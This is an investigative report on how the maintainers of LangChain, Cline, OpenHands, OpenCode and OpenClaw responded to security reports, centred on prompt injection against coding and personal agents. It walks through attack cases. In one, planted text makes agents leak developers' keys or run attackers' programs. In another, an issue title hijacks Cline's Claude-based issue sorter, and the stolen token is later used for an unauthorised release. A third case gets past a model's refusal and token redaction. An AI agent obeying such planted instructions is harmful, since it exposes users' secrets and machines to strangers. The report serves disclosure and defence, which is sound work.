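| February 2026 | Excluded as non-production code | Usually out of scope "without demonstrated exploitability" | Up to $4,000 |
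| December 2026 | Not named in the general rules | In scope only as a route to a flaw in the framework's code | No bounties |

LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026), dated 9 February, required reporters to demonstrate a realistic consequence. It set targets of four business days for a first response and fifteen for triage, and prohibited publication without LangChain's written permission. The pull request that added this text to the code repository also included a reward scale, which offered $2,000 to $4,000 for critical flaws and gave as one example a vulnerability that exposes secrets from the environment. Porat's report would have fit that description, and LangChain had paid $4,000 for it.

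By December 2026 LangChain was taking reports through another platform, Intigriti, under a more explicit rule. It now accepts a report of prompt injection only if the injection lets an attacker exploit a flaw in the framework's code. The policy also excludes flaws in developers' own code and flaws that appear only when someone changes the default settings.

Planted text might lead an agent to send a private file to a stranger, using a mail tool that works as its developers intended. Under the February policy, it was somewhat unclear whether a report of this was in scope. The reporter could demonstrate a real consequence, but the policy excluded problems that affected LangChain's users without a vulnerability under LangChain's control. Under the December rule, the report is clearly out of scope. LangGraph's maintainers have closed one outside report as by design.

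The application's developer is then responsible for preventing the loss. LangChain's *Security policy* advises developers to assume that a model may do anything its permissions allow, and therefore to limit those permissions and run agents in a sandbox. This is close to David C's advice to contain the damage with ordinary code. LangChain's advice is sound, but it only protects users whose developers follow it.

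Kennedy's proposed documents explain in more detail what LangChain's maintainers consider the framework's responsibility. They treat model output as untrusted when it enters the framework, which must check the output's structure but not its meaning. They also describe a tool that passes model-written commands to the operating system without validating them. The documents list this as by design and leave isolation to separate execution policies. LangChain thus still has a component that runs what the model writes, as the calculator did in 2023, but the proposal discloses the risk and the framework provides ways to contain it. Kennedy used AI agents to draft the documents and checked the findings against the code. Eugene Yurtsev, a maintainer who reviewed the documents, objected that one passage made a template sandbox sound safer than it was.

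By early December 2026 the Intigriti programme had received 190 submissions and accepted 25 of them, or 13%. Some of the others may still have been waiting for a decision. LangChain's page also shows $13,250 in payouts, although the programme no longer offers bounties. The page does not list prompt injection reports separately, so readers cannot tell how many reporters have been turned away under the new rule.

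## Cline: three sets of reports and a compromised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that reads and edits a project's files and runs commands on the developer's computer. Most people run it inside an editor such as VS Code, though there is also a command-line version. LangChain's maintainers can often say that the developer who built an application on their library is responsible for a problem. Cline's maintainers have less room to do so because they ship a finished agent and choose its default settings. The company behind Cline, Cline Bot, says it has raised $32 million, and in 2026 it put the number of people using its VS Code extension at 11 million.

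Between May 2025 and January 2026, the researcher Johann Rehberger, the security company Mindgard and the researcher Adnan Khan each privately reported flaws to Cline. All three then spent weeks trying to get an answer.

### Rehberger: a public issue after 35 days

Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported several flaws on 29 May 2025 through the security tab of Cline's GitHub repository. The blog post *Cline* describes one of them. If a developer asked Cline to explain a file containing planted text, Cline could read the developer's stored passwords and keys and send them to an attacker without asking for approval. The leak was possible because Cline's chat window automatically loaded content from outside websites.

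Rehberger suggested that Cline stop loading content from untrusted sites and turn off automatic approval by default. The first change mattered more because manually approving every file would only limit what an attacker could collect. Anything private already in the conversation could still leak, so users who had chosen risky settings were not entirely to blame. Microsoft had promptly fixed a similar flaw in Copilot Chat the year before.

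By 3 July, 35 days after Rehberger reported the flaws, his reports still showed no activity. He opened a public issue titled "Security Vulnerability Reports are not being looked at". Cline's maintainers acted on the issue and closed it the same day, but nobody followed up on the flaws. Rehberger published his findings more than 90 days after reporting them, so on 27 August at the earliest, and left out the central part of the attack text because the attack still worked.

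In Cline's issue tracker, a complaint about unread security reports appears to have been resolved within a day, but the issue's status shows only that the discussion ended, as with the issues that a bot closed at LangChain.

### Mindgard: 63 days to a reply

Mindgard filed four reports through the same channel on 27 August 2025. According to Mindgard's *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025), the company had begun examining Cline five days earlier and found the flaws in two days.

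It considered three of the flaws critical. In one, planted text in a source file could make Cline send a developer's secret key to an attacker. In the other two, a hostile code repository could make Cline run an attacker's program on the developer's computer once the developer opened the repository and asked Cline to analyse it. The fourth flaw was minor. An error message revealed the source of a free model that Cline was offering anonymously.

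The critical flaws worked with Cline's default settings. By default, if the model classified a command as safe, Cline ran it without asking the developer. The model classified the command after processing the attacker's text, so an attacker who could influence the model's actions could also influence whether Cline asked for permission. The CVE Program's current rule on insecure defaults, which came into force a year later, would have made it somewhat difficult for Cline to dismiss the reports as a matter of user choice.

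Mindgard received a support ticket number on the day it reported. It wrote to Cline's support address on 5 September, 14 October and 16 October but got no reply. On 28 October it asked on LinkedIn for a contact on the Cline team. Cline's vice-president of engineering emailed the next day, 63 days after the original reports.

The email acknowledged the flaws and confirmed that Cline had dealt with the error message. For the prompt-injection flaws, Cline planned to update its documentation and guidance, but it didn't commit to any change in the software. Mindgard replied the same day that Cline should address these flaws itself and not rely solely on the model makers' defences. Mindgard received no answer to this reply or to two messages in November announcing its plan to publish. It published its post on 18 November, 83 days after the reports.

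On 31 October, two days after the email that had promised only documentation, Mindgard tested the latest version of Cline before publishing and found that its attacks no longer worked. In one test Cline noticed the planted instructions and refused to follow them, in another it recognised the command as malicious, and in the third it ignored the instructions without comment. All three results look like better judgment by the model, which may have come from changes to Cline's instructions or from a better model. The tests do not show that Cline had added limits in ordinary code, which David C recommends.

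Mindgard repeatedly asked Cline what it had changed without finding out, and warned that variations of the attacks might still work. The case therefore falls between a documented risk and a fix without an advisory. Cline had not made the four draft advisories public when Mindgard published its findings, so users had to learn about the flaws from Mindgard.

### An AI issue sorter with broad permissions

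Khan's report concerned how Cline's maintainers ran their own repository, not the agent they gave to users. On 21 December 2025, the maintainers added an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort new issues. It read each issue, looked through the code and wrote a first response. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes the aim as reducing the burden on maintainers. That is understandable, since any of the project's millions of users can open an issue.

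Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the sorter. Willison (2026) explains in *6th March 2026* that Cline's prompt to Claude included the issue's title. The sorter could also run programs, so a stranger could put instructions in a title and have the sorter carry them out. Khan tried this on a copy of the repository, and Claude followed the planted instructions every time.

An issue sorter has to read strangers' text, so the main protection is to limit what it can do afterwards. Cline had done some of this. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the sorter could write to issues but could only read the code. But it could also run programs on the project's build system, which let an attacker use it to reach the credentials Cline used to publish nightly test versions. Those credentials also worked for normal releases, so an attacker who obtained them could have sent a malicious update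 to every developer whose copy of Cline updated automatically.

There was little doubt that Cline was responsible. Anthropic had made the model and the software that connected it to GitHub, but Cline had decided who could trigger the sorter and which tools it had. Khan recommended restricting the sorter to reading files and the few GitHub actions it needed, and using separate credentials for test versions. In the meantime, Cline could have removed the danger by switching the sorter off, without affecting anyone's use of the product.

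Khan found the flaw in late December and reported it on 1 January 2026, 11 days after the maintainers had introduced it.

| Date | Days since report | What Khan did | Cline's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 0 | Filed a private report on GitHub and emailed the contact on Cline's trust page | None |
| 8 January | 7 | Emailed a Cline developer, after another researcher had asked the team on Discord | None |
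| 18 January | 17 | Sent a direct message on X to Cline's chief executive | None |
| 7 February | 37 | Emailed Cline again | A ticket number |
| 9 February | 39 | Published the flaw | Removed the sorter within about 30 minutes |

Khan sent his report on New Year's Day, but the holiday explains a delay of a few days at most. The repair was not difficult either, since it consisted mainly of deleting an optional tool. Cline later sent Khan three messages, none of which explained why nobody had answered. Rehberger and Mindgard had already warned publicly that the company was neglecting private reports, Rehberger in an issue in July and Mindgard in a timeline in November, 44 days before Khan wrote. In December the maintainers had automated their first response to public issues. Khan's private report was about that automation, and it went unanswered for more than a month.

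In all three cases, Cline first reacted within a day of a public post. It closed Rehberger's issue the same day, answered Mindgard the day after the LinkedIn message, and removed the sorter half an hour after Khan's blog post. Private messages had produced ticket numbers at most. Other researchers seeing this could reasonably conclude that there was little point in waiting before going public.

Only Khan's post led to a quick repair, though. Khan had published the whole method, which made the danger immediate, and the flaw threatened both Cline's users and its control over its own releases. Cline could also fix it without giving up anything users valued. This last reason fits the pattern at LangChain, where the maintainers repaired flaws most readily if they could keep the feature, but the Cline cases can't show which of the three reasons mattered most.

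### The wrong token and the release of 17 February

Cline wrote to Khan on 10 February. It confirmed that it had removed the sorter and said it had replaced the relevant credentials. It also said that production releases required a maintainer's approval, which had "helped reduce exposure". But anyone with the right credentials could bypass that approval by publishing a version directly.

The same day, Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working credentials for two of the services Cline used to distribute its software. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had now replaced all its publishing credentials. It said it had also checked every release since 21 December, including 41 on npm, the registry that carries the command-line version, and found no unauthorised ones. It concluded that users didn't need to do anything. Two days earlier,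 Khan had advised users not to update the command-line version until Cline had dealt with the risk.

Cline was wrong about the credentials. Publishing to npm requires a token, which works like a password. On 9 February Cline had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. According to its post-mortem, it had checked its work on an npm page that lists an organisation's tokens. The page showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the kind that had been exposed. The mistake was easy to make on 9 February but harder to excuse after the anonymous warning, and Cline later told Khan that it should have investigated more carefully.

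grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, a widely shared account, has Cline discovering the error on 11 February and replacing the credentials again. This doesn't fit Cline's own messages. Cline was still describing the replacement as complete on 11 February, and it revoked the exposed token only on 17 February, after someone had used it.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time that day, an unknown person published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It differed from the previous version only in an added instruction to install OpenClaw, the personal agent, on the user's computer without asking. Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later, partly because it had come from a user account rather than Cline's usual automated process. Cline published a clean version at 11:23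 a.m. and deprecated the unauthorised one at 11:30, about eight hours after its release. The Hacker News (2026) noted that the extensions for VS Code and JetBrains editors were not affected.

People and automated systems downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times. One person or build system can download a package repeatedly, so this doesn't mean 4,000 developers' machines, despite the title of grith's account. The security company Socket, in a report excerpted in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, put the package's usual downloads at around 90,000 a week, or roughly 4,300 in eight hours. Downloads were therefore close to normal, and StepSecurity's early detection doesn't seem to have kept many people from installing the unauthorised version.

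Cline rated the incident as low severity in its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), reasoning that OpenClaw was legitimate software and that users could remove it. The security researcher Michael Bargury disagreed, calling the severity "as high as it gets" in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). Likhith also thought OpenClaw was dangerous to install without consent, since it can have access to the whole disk and keep running in the background. Likhith cited a critical flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the unauthorised release installed the newest version.

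The low rating is defensible for what this release did, since Cline found no evidence that anyone's data had been exposed. But it does not reflect that the person who published the release could have used the same token to distribute malware to the same users. The advisory also has no CWE label and mentions neither prompt injection nor the issue sorter. A researcher counting prompt-injection advisories would probably miss it, even though the attack almost certainly began with planted text.

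### Did full disclosure cause the attack?

Khan published on 9 February, and the unauthorised release appeared on 17 February. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure. On its own, this timing suggests that the attacker may have learned the method from Khan's post, which would be a strong argument against full disclosure.

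Bargury found evidence that the attack had begun earlier. Using GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, Bargury recovered a deleted issue opened in Cline's repository early on 28 January (UTC). The issue appeared 27 days after Khan's private report and 12 days before the blog post. Its title contained planted instructions for the sorter, copied from Khan's tests. About five minutes later, the same account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". The account opened and closed more test issues over the next few days.

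Khan had separately noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly release process between 31 January and 3 February, and thought someone had tampered with it. Khan described the failures in the original post, before anyone had traced the hostile issue. The two findings support each other and suggest that the attacker had obtained the credentials before Khan published.

The attacker probably found the method in Khan's test repository. Khan had tested the flaw on a public copy of Cline's repository. This avoided any danger to the real project, but a private copy would have been safer, because anyone could see the test issues from 2 January. Khan confirmed to Bargury that the repository had been public "until recently", and denied owning the account behind the hostile issue. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably watching Khan's activity on GitHub. If so, Khan inadvertently helped the attacker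 through the public tests while still trying to report the flaw privately.

Bargury's investigation relied on an AI forensic tool called Raptor. The first account of it, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, wrongly dated Khan's post to 7 February and described the sorter as Cline's own agent, when it was Claude. The later report corrected both errors. Both reports give the same date for the hostile issue, which is before either date given for Khan's post.

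It is not certain that the person who opened the issue in January also used the token in February. Bargury is highly confident that the same person did both, while Khan only presumes so. In principle, someone else could have read the blog post and exploited the sorter before Cline removed it, but they would have had about half an hour. The account that Bargury traced had been active for days.

Khan's post may still have influenced the timing. The attacker apparently had the token for at least two weeks without using it, and published the release only after the flaw had become public and Cline had declared the matter closed. Perhaps the attacker wanted to use the token before it stopped working, or to prove that Cline had missed it. Bargury suspects that a bug hunter was demonstrating the flaw, because the addition was harmless and the same account had just tested a New Relic repository that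 invited people to look for flaws. But a bug hunter acting in good faith would not normally install software on thousands of strangers' computers. Nobody has publicly established the attacker's identity or motive.

On balance, Khan's post probably reduced the harm. Without it, the sorter would have stayed in place longer, and the attacker might have kept valid credentials for all three distribution services. After the post, Cline replaced the credentials for the two marketplaces that distribute its editor extension, which has far more users than the command-line program. It failed to do so only for npm, the service the attacker targeted.

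A better objection is that Khan's post described the complete method while the sorter was still running, and Khan could not have known that Cline would react in half an hour. Khan expected the post to get a response where private messages had failed, but Mindgard had got an answer in a day by asking publicly for a contact, without describing any flaw. GitHub recommends much the same approach for projects with no security policy. Khan could have tried that first, although the other researcher's request on Discord had achieved nothing, and Rehberger's public complaint had led only to a closed issue.

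The argument about disclosure also tends to distract from the four weeks before the hostile issue. LangChain's triage target of fifteen business days, counted from 1 January, would have given Cline until about 22 January, almost a week before the attacker opened the issue. If Cline had looked at the report by then and acted as quickly as it did on 9 February, this attack would have failed.

### Cline's promises and later reports

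In its message of 11 February, Cline called its response time "unacceptable" and agreed that Khan should not have had to publish to get the flaw fixed. It promised to promptly triage and answer reports sent through GitHub or its security inbox. In its post-mortem, Cline also acknowledged that it had not addressed the report until Khan published. Cline said it was working on a safer design for any future AI tool that sorts issues, with stricter limits on permissions and access to secrets.

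After the unauthorised release, Cline also announced that it now published to npm through an automated process that proves where each version came from. Likhith found that earlier legitimate versions had already used this process. If that is right, the safer method did not prevent the attack because the old token still worked.

The first public test of Cline's promise came in the spring, when the security company Oasis found a serious flaw in Kanban, Cline's task management feature. Any website a developer visited could read information about their work and send commands to the agent. Layani (2026) says in *Cross the Cline* that Oasis reported the flaw before publishing on 7 May, and that version 0.1.66 fixes it. Layani told a reporter that the Cline team "responded very quickly after the disclosure" and was great to work with, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets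 Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents*.

None of the earlier reporters could have said that, but Oasis did not publish the date of its report, so outsiders can't count the days as they can for the first three cases. The earliest date on record is 5 May, when GitHub reserved an identifier for the flaw, according to MITRE's *Cline Kanban Server has a Cross-Origin WebSocket Hijacking Vulnerability* (2026). The CVE record became public on 1 June, 25 days after Oasis's post.

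A similar flaw then turned up in another Cline dashboard. The US National Vulnerability Database published *CVE-2026-59723 Detail* (2026) on 8 July, after version 3.0.30 had included a fix. Coordinated disclosure is supposed to follow this order. But nearly the same mistake appeared in two components within about two months, and a thorough response to the first report might have included a search for similar flaws.

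Both cases suggest that Cline now handles reports faster, but both involved a missing check on who was connecting to the software, which the maintainers could add without restricting what the agent does. Rehberger and Mindgard had reported a harder problem, an agent that reads hostile text and then acts on it with the user's permissions. No similar report with a published timeline has followed, so it isn't clear whether Cline would now change the software or again offer documentation.

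As of June 2026, Cline's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* invited researchers to report flaws through the company's disclosure programme. It set no deadline for a reply, so researchers had to decide how long to wait before going public.

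## OpenHands and OpenCode: how two small teams answered outside reports

In its messages to Khan, Cline did not explain why nobody had answered him. The teams behind two other open-source coding agents, OpenHands and OpenCode, also left outside reports unanswered, but both later published statements that help explain why. The reports to OpenHands concerned prompt injection. The report to OpenCode concerned a conventional flaw that did not involve a language model, but it is an unusually clear example of how a report can get lost.

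### OpenHands: an acknowledgement, then silence

OpenHands, formerly OpenDevin, comes from the company All Hands AI. Developers can run it on their own machines or use the company's cloud service. On 6 August 2025 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded nearly 62,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 403 open issues for it. The index listed a code of conduct among the project's standard files, but no security policy.

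Rehberger reported two flaws on 13 March 2025 through the security tab of OpenHands's GitHub repository, eleven weeks before reporting similar problems to Cline. Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* describes how OpenHands could leak a developer's GitHub access token. The title uses Willison's name for an agent that holds private data, reads strangers' text and can send data out. Text planted in a web page, a source file or an uploaded document could trigger the leak, and the developer did not have to click on anything because the chat window automatically loaded images from outside sites. The model refused to send the token at first, and OpenHands hid the token when it recognised it in the agent's output, but Rehberger got past both defences. He recommended loading images only from trusted sites.

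Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* covers the other flaw. Rehberger asked the agent only to load a web page. Text on the page led it to download and run a program that gave an attacker remote control of the agent's environment. He had used almost the same text against an Anthropic agent months earlier. This flaw was much harder to repair because running programs is a large part of a coding agent's purpose. Rehberger suggested that All Hands AI warn users about prompt injection in its documentation, let them restrict the agent's outgoing connections, and make the agent ask before running commands or moving between websites.

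Rehberger followed up on 20 March and got no response. On 30 March he opened a public issue complaining that nobody was triaging security reports, and someone there confirmed that the team would look at his. He had hoped to present the leak and its fix in a conference keynote, but took it out because there was no fix. He asked again on 18 June, a week after the usual 90-day disclosure period had ended, and heard nothing. On 10 July he told the company that he would publish in August.

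The two posts appeared on 9 and 10 August, in a series of 29 posts listed in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*. All Hands AI replied on the day of the first post, almost five months after the report. Rehberger had emailed the company outside the reporting channel the day before, so it may have been replying to that email rather than to the post.

### All Hands AI's view of the risk

Robert Brennan published the company's answer, *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* (2025), on 14 August. He called prompt injection a serious problem for agents like OpenHands, which usually work unsupervised. In his tests, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to follow planted requests, but when the web address looked more innocent, the agent went as far as trying to inspect the program it had been told to run. Brennan concluded that a model's refusal is only "a soft block" and that other models might be easier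 to fool. Rehberger had reached the same conclusion in March.

They disagreed about how likely an attack was. Brennan compared the risk to that of installing software packages written by strangers, which developers do every day and which occasionally goes badly wrong. He argued that an attacker would have to persuade a user to point OpenHands at hostile material, because the agent doesn't normally visit unfamiliar pages on its own. He advised sticking to trusted sources and wrote that the company had not yet seen a real attack.

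Rehberger, by contrast, had observed that coding agents often look things up on the web without being told to, and that many readily follow links, so a developer may never choose the malicious page. An agent that works through GitHub issues also routinely reads text written by strangers. Rehberger seems to have the stronger argument. Less than six months after Brennan's post, someone attacked Cline's issue sorter through an issue title, without having to persuade a user to do anything.

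Brennan was less sure of the defences than of the threat. He described asking the user to confirm each action as a stopgap that takes away much of an agent's value. OpenHands also had a security analyser, built with the company Invariant Labs, that looked for dangerous actions. OpenHands runs each conversation inside a container, an isolated environment that keeps the agent away from the developer's own files, but Brennan acknowledged that a container doesn't protect secrets the agent needs inside it. He put more trust in fixed rules, such as a list of the only websites the agent may contact. Large organisations that host OpenHands themselves can enforce such rules with tools they already own, but he expected small start-ups to lack those tools.

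None of this fixes the image leak. According to Embrace The Red, the container doesn't prevent it because the user's own machine sends the request for the image. Network rules around the container would miss that request for the same reason.

### What OpenHands fixed and what it documented

By 2026 OpenHands had done much of what Rehberger suggested for the harder flaw. OpenHands' *Security & Action Confirmation*, a guide for developers, describes an analyser that rates the risk of each action and a policy that decides which ratings require the user's approval. Some of the checks are fixed rules in ordinary code, so instructions in planted text can't override them. If checks disagree, the highest definite rating applies. The documentation warns that these rules are not "a complete prompt-injection solution" and do not replace a sandbox.

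Other ratings come from the model itself. OpenHands describes recording "LLM-provided risk levels" as one of the security system's main tasks. Mindgard showed with Cline that planted text can influence such a judgment. Users who rely only on the model's ratings are therefore less protected than the two-part design suggests.

The remote-control issue thus ended roughly as a documented risk with some optional protection. The image leak has no publicly documented outcome. After the release of version 1.6.0 on 30 March 2026, Snyk listed one known vulnerability for the OpenHands package, which was unrelated to Rehberger's reports. All Hands AI may have changed how the chat window loads images, but users had no advisory about such a change.

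GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenHands is Vulnerable to Command Injection through its Git Diff Handler* (2026) describes that single vulnerability, a conventional bug that let a logged-in user slip commands into a feature that displays changes to files. The project fixed it in version 1.5.0, published an advisory on 23 March rating it "high" severity, and obtained a CVE. According to the advisory, such a user can already tell the agent to run commands, though the bug bypasses the normal channels. By contrast, the project gave no public notice of the earlier flaw that let a stranger's web page steal an access token. The conventional bug was of a familiar kind that is easy to repair and label. It also reached the project a year later, when All Hands AI may have been better organised.

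### OpenCode: a report to an address that nobody read

The company Anomaly maintains OpenCode, a coding agent that developers use mainly in a terminal. Until version 1.0.216, starting OpenCode also started a local web service that accepted commands without checking who had sent them. Any other program on the computer could use the service, and so could a website the developer visited, much as in the later Cline Kanban flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) gives the flaw in OpenCode a severity of 8.8.

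The reporter, credited as Cybershadow in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-2315* (2026), emailed a support address on 17 November 2025. OpenCode's main repository had no proper security policy, so Cybershadow had followed the policy in a related repository for a JavaScript toolkit. Nobody replied. The maintainers published OpenCode's *Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* (2026) on 12 January, 56 days after the email. To their credit, they left the reporter's note about the unanswered email at the top.

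Going public did not guarantee attention either. AlexAltea had reproduced the flaw, but their post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, *OpenCode AI coding agent hit by critical unauthenticated RCE vulnerability*, got three points and the reply "Probably nothing". In another thread there, an OpenCode maintainer who posts as thdxr joined a long argument.

The maintainer, thdxr, wrote that the team had "done a poor job handling these security reports". The number of users had grown quickly, and hundreds of issues were arriving every day through various channels. The address Cybershadow had found belonged to a different repository, and nobody monitored it. thdxr accepted that the team was at fault for not having a proper policy in the main repository, and blamed his own inexperience. The team was still learning how CVEs work. It planned to take advice that week, find money for a bug bounty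 and commission audits.

This explains the November email well, but it may not explain everything. One commenter wrote that the reporter had tried repeatedly to reach the team, while the advisory mentions only the first attempt. The maintainer also said the team had fixed the flaw as soon as it heard about it. Outsiders can't check this because the advisory doesn't give the date the report finally got through.

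### Is switching a feature off a fix?

The maintainers' main change was to stop the service from starting automatically. BoredPositron, a commenter in the same discussion, did not consider this a fix, arguing that the team had made users responsible for security without telling them that turning the service back on would expose their machines. Another commenter, varenc, thought that limiting which websites could connect was a huge improvement but left the service open to malicious programs already on the computer. Varenc then noticed that the team had added a password option and congratulated them.

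BoredPositron's objection was fair at the time, but it understates how much a default matters. Most people who install a coding agent have no reason to run a web service alongside it, and updating made them safe. Those who do want the service can set a password. The CVE Program's later rule on insecure defaults makes nearly the same distinction. The missing documentation was the stronger part of the complaint, and OpenCode has since addressed it by telling users in its policy to set a password and having the service display a warning if they don't.

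The policy goes further, though. OpenCode's *Security*, in a copy of the repository on the hosting site GitCode, makes users responsible for securing the service and adds that "any functionality it provides is not a vulnerability". Read literally, this could exclude real bugs. In January OpenCode published a second advisory, summarised in GitLab's *CVE-2026-22813* (2026), for a bug in its web interface that let a hostile website run commands on the developer's computer. Users who choose to run a service still depend on the maintainers to fix bugs like that one. LangChain's exclusion of its whole experimental package was too broad in the same way.

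### What the two projects offer now

OpenCode's policy does not mention prompt injection, but it excludes many reports of it. OpenCode has no sandbox. It asks for confirmation before running commands or changing files, but the policy describes this as a convenience that keeps users aware of what the agent is doing, "not designed to provide security isolation", so bypassing the confirmation is out of scope. The policy also excludes the behaviour of outside MCP servers that the user has connected, which would cover planted text arriving through one of them. It excludes malicious configuration files on the grounds that users control their own configuration, though that reasoning is weaker if the file comes with a repository that somebody else wrote.

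The policy is at least clear to developers, advising anyone who needs real isolation to run OpenCode in a container or a virtual machine. But people who see a permission prompt will naturally assume that it protects them. Another commenter on Hacker News, kaliszad, had the impression that many people run such agents on their laptops with almost no separation from everything else.

| | OpenHands | OpenCode |
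|---|---|---|
| Security policy | Yes, last updated in October 2025 | Yes, in the main repository |
| Where to report | A security email address | GitHub's private form, then an email address if nobody acknowledges the report within six business days |
| Bounty | None | Planned in January 2026, absent from the policy |
| Audits | Not mentioned in the policy | Planned in January 2026, absent from the policy |
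| Prompt injection | Documentation calls the protection incomplete; the policy is silent | Not named, but the policy excludes several of its usual routes and effects |

All Hands AI's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks reporters not to tell anyone else about a flaw. It sets no deadline for a reply and no date after which reporters may publish. Rehberger waited almost five months without being asked to keep quiet, and a researcher who followed this policy could wait indefinitely. OpenCode's six-day rule is more useful because a reporter who hears nothing knows when and where to try again.

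OpenCode also threatens to ban anyone who submits an AI-generated security report, because it receives more of them than it can review. A shorter copy of the policy in another repository has neither this threat nor any reporting instructions, so the team may have added both later. OpenCode's policy does not define "AI generated", and a strict reader might have rejected Cybershadow's report. That report credits Claude with helping to analyse the code, score the severity and write the text, although Cybershadow did the testing.

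### Three causes of silence

A reporter who gets no answer usually can't tell why. The report may never have reached anyone, the team may have been too busy, or the maintainers may have doubted that it described a flaw. Each cause has a different remedy, and the two cases help to distinguish the causes.

OpenCode had no working channel for reports. Cybershadow followed the only policy available, as a careful reporter should, but got no reply. KolenCh, also writing on Hacker News, argued that complete silence after several urgent emails most likely means nobody received them, and that a reporter should try another route before doing anything else. This is the easiest problem to fix. A short policy file and an inbox that somebody reads would probably have saved most of the 56 days.

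A project that lacks a reporting channel may also lack the staff to handle reports. Even if Cybershadow's email had gone to the right place, it would have been one of hundreds of messages that day. A bounty may not help, because money attracts bad reports as well as good ones. Varenc, who had once helped run a bounty programme, recalled that 95% of the submissions were long and plausible but had no substance. Some commenters wanted a paid service to sort the reports, while Rygian thought OpenCode should spend the money on training its developers in secure design.

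OpenHands' reporting channel worked from at least 30 March 2025, when someone publicly acknowledged the report, so the four months of silence that followed must have had another cause. The team may have been overworked, with hundreds of issues open. But the company found time to write a detailed article within days of Rehberger's posts. The article suggests that the company saw hostile web pages as a risk for users to manage, much like untrusted packages. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) took a similar view of the whole August series. He thought that most of the flaws vendors had left unfixed were ones whose repair would make the tool much less useful.

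This fits the remote-control report but not the image leak. A coding agent loses very little by refusing images from unknown sites, and Embrace The Red lists the same kind of leak as fixed in Amp, another coding agent. All Hands AI could have fixed the image leak and declined to fix the remote-control flaw. If it did doubt that the remote-control flaw was a vulnerability, hiring more people to sort reports would not have resolved that. It needed to tell Rehberger, who could then have warned users in April instead of August.

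## OpenClaw: what its security policy excludes

OpenClaw's maintainers have set out in unusual detail which reports they accept, so people who report prompt injection to them can often predict whether their findings will be considered vulnerabilities. Rehberger, by contrast, waited almost five months without learning whether All Hands AI considered his findings vulnerabilities.

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people talk to through messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It runs on the user's own computer or a rented server, where it can execute commands, read and write files, open web pages and send messages in the user's name. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It was then renamed Moltbot, and was called OpenClaw by the end of January 2026. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next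 AI Security Crisis*, it gained 85,000 GitHub stars in about a week that month, more than OpenHands had the previous August. On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, and SecurityWeek reported that the project would pass to a foundation with financial and technical support from OpenAI.

### How the wording changed

OpenClaw added a list of out-of-scope reports to its security policy on 30 January 2026. Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded the security firm Dvuln and is responsible for security at OpenClaw, revised the policy on 8 February. The list then had three entries: exposure to the public internet, uses that the documentation advises against, and "Prompt injection attacks". O'Reilly didn't mention the list in his description of the revision, so the entry on prompt injection was probably there from the start.

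Read literally, the entry excluded every report that involved prompt injection, even one about an ordinary bug that planted text could trigger. In practice, the maintainers were less strict. In mid-February they fixed a flaw in which OpenClaw copied the name of its working folder into the model's instructions without cleaning it, so a specially written folder name could add its own instructions. The advisory, reproduced by OSV (2026), describes the consequence as prompt injection and lists 2026.2.15 as the first fixed version. OpenClaw numbered its releases by date at the time, and the policy in version 2026.2.22, a week later, still excluded prompt injection without exception.

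| Version of the policy | Exclusion of prompt injection | Entries on the out-of-scope list |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2026 | All "Prompt injection attacks" | 3 |
| Release 2026.2.22 | The same | 5 |
| A later revision | The same, but a new list of false positives mentions only injection "without a boundary bypass" | 7 |
| The next known revision | Only injection without a bypass of a policy, authentication or sandbox boundary | 8 |
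| Latest known text | The same | 18 |

The policy therefore contradicted itself for a short time. It could be used to justify either accepting or rejecting a report of a sandbox escape through prompt injection. The next revision fixed this by narrowing the exclusion.

The maintainers probably made that change in the last week of February or soon after. The narrowed policy describes OpenClaw as a personal assistant with one trusted operator, which the previous version did not. OpenClaw's separate security documentation gained the same description between 22 and 26 February.

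OpenClaw does not appear to have published an argument for the change, but the revised policy contains the reasoning. Under that policy, the model is "not a trusted principal", meaning that nobody should rely on it to protect anything, and planted text may manipulate it. Protection has to come from logins, limits on tools, sandboxes and approval checks. Because the maintainers already expect that an injection can persuade the model, it exposes a fault in OpenClaw only if it also gets past one of these protections.

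Although the entry on prompt injection became narrower, the list of exclusions grew from 3 entries to 18. Most of the additions are precise, but the early entry on uses that the documentation advises against is open-ended. For example, the documentation now advises against giving tools to an agent that runs on a small or old model. A maintainer could cite that advice to close a report about a real sandbox escape if the reporter had tested it with such a model.

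### One trusted operator

Each OpenClaw installation has a gateway, the program that connects the messaging accounts to the agent and its tools. The maintainers treat everyone who can log in to a gateway as a trusted operator and don't promise to protect operators of the same gateway from one another. They advise people who don't trust each other to run separate gateways, ideally on separate machines.

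This assumption rules out many reports in advance. The policy treats one operator's ability to read another's chat history as expected behaviour. Plugins have the same powers as OpenClaw, so the policy also excludes reports of damage done by a malicious plugin after an operator installed it. Anyone who can edit OpenClaw's settings or the agent's memory files, where it keeps notes between conversations, also counts as a trusted operator.

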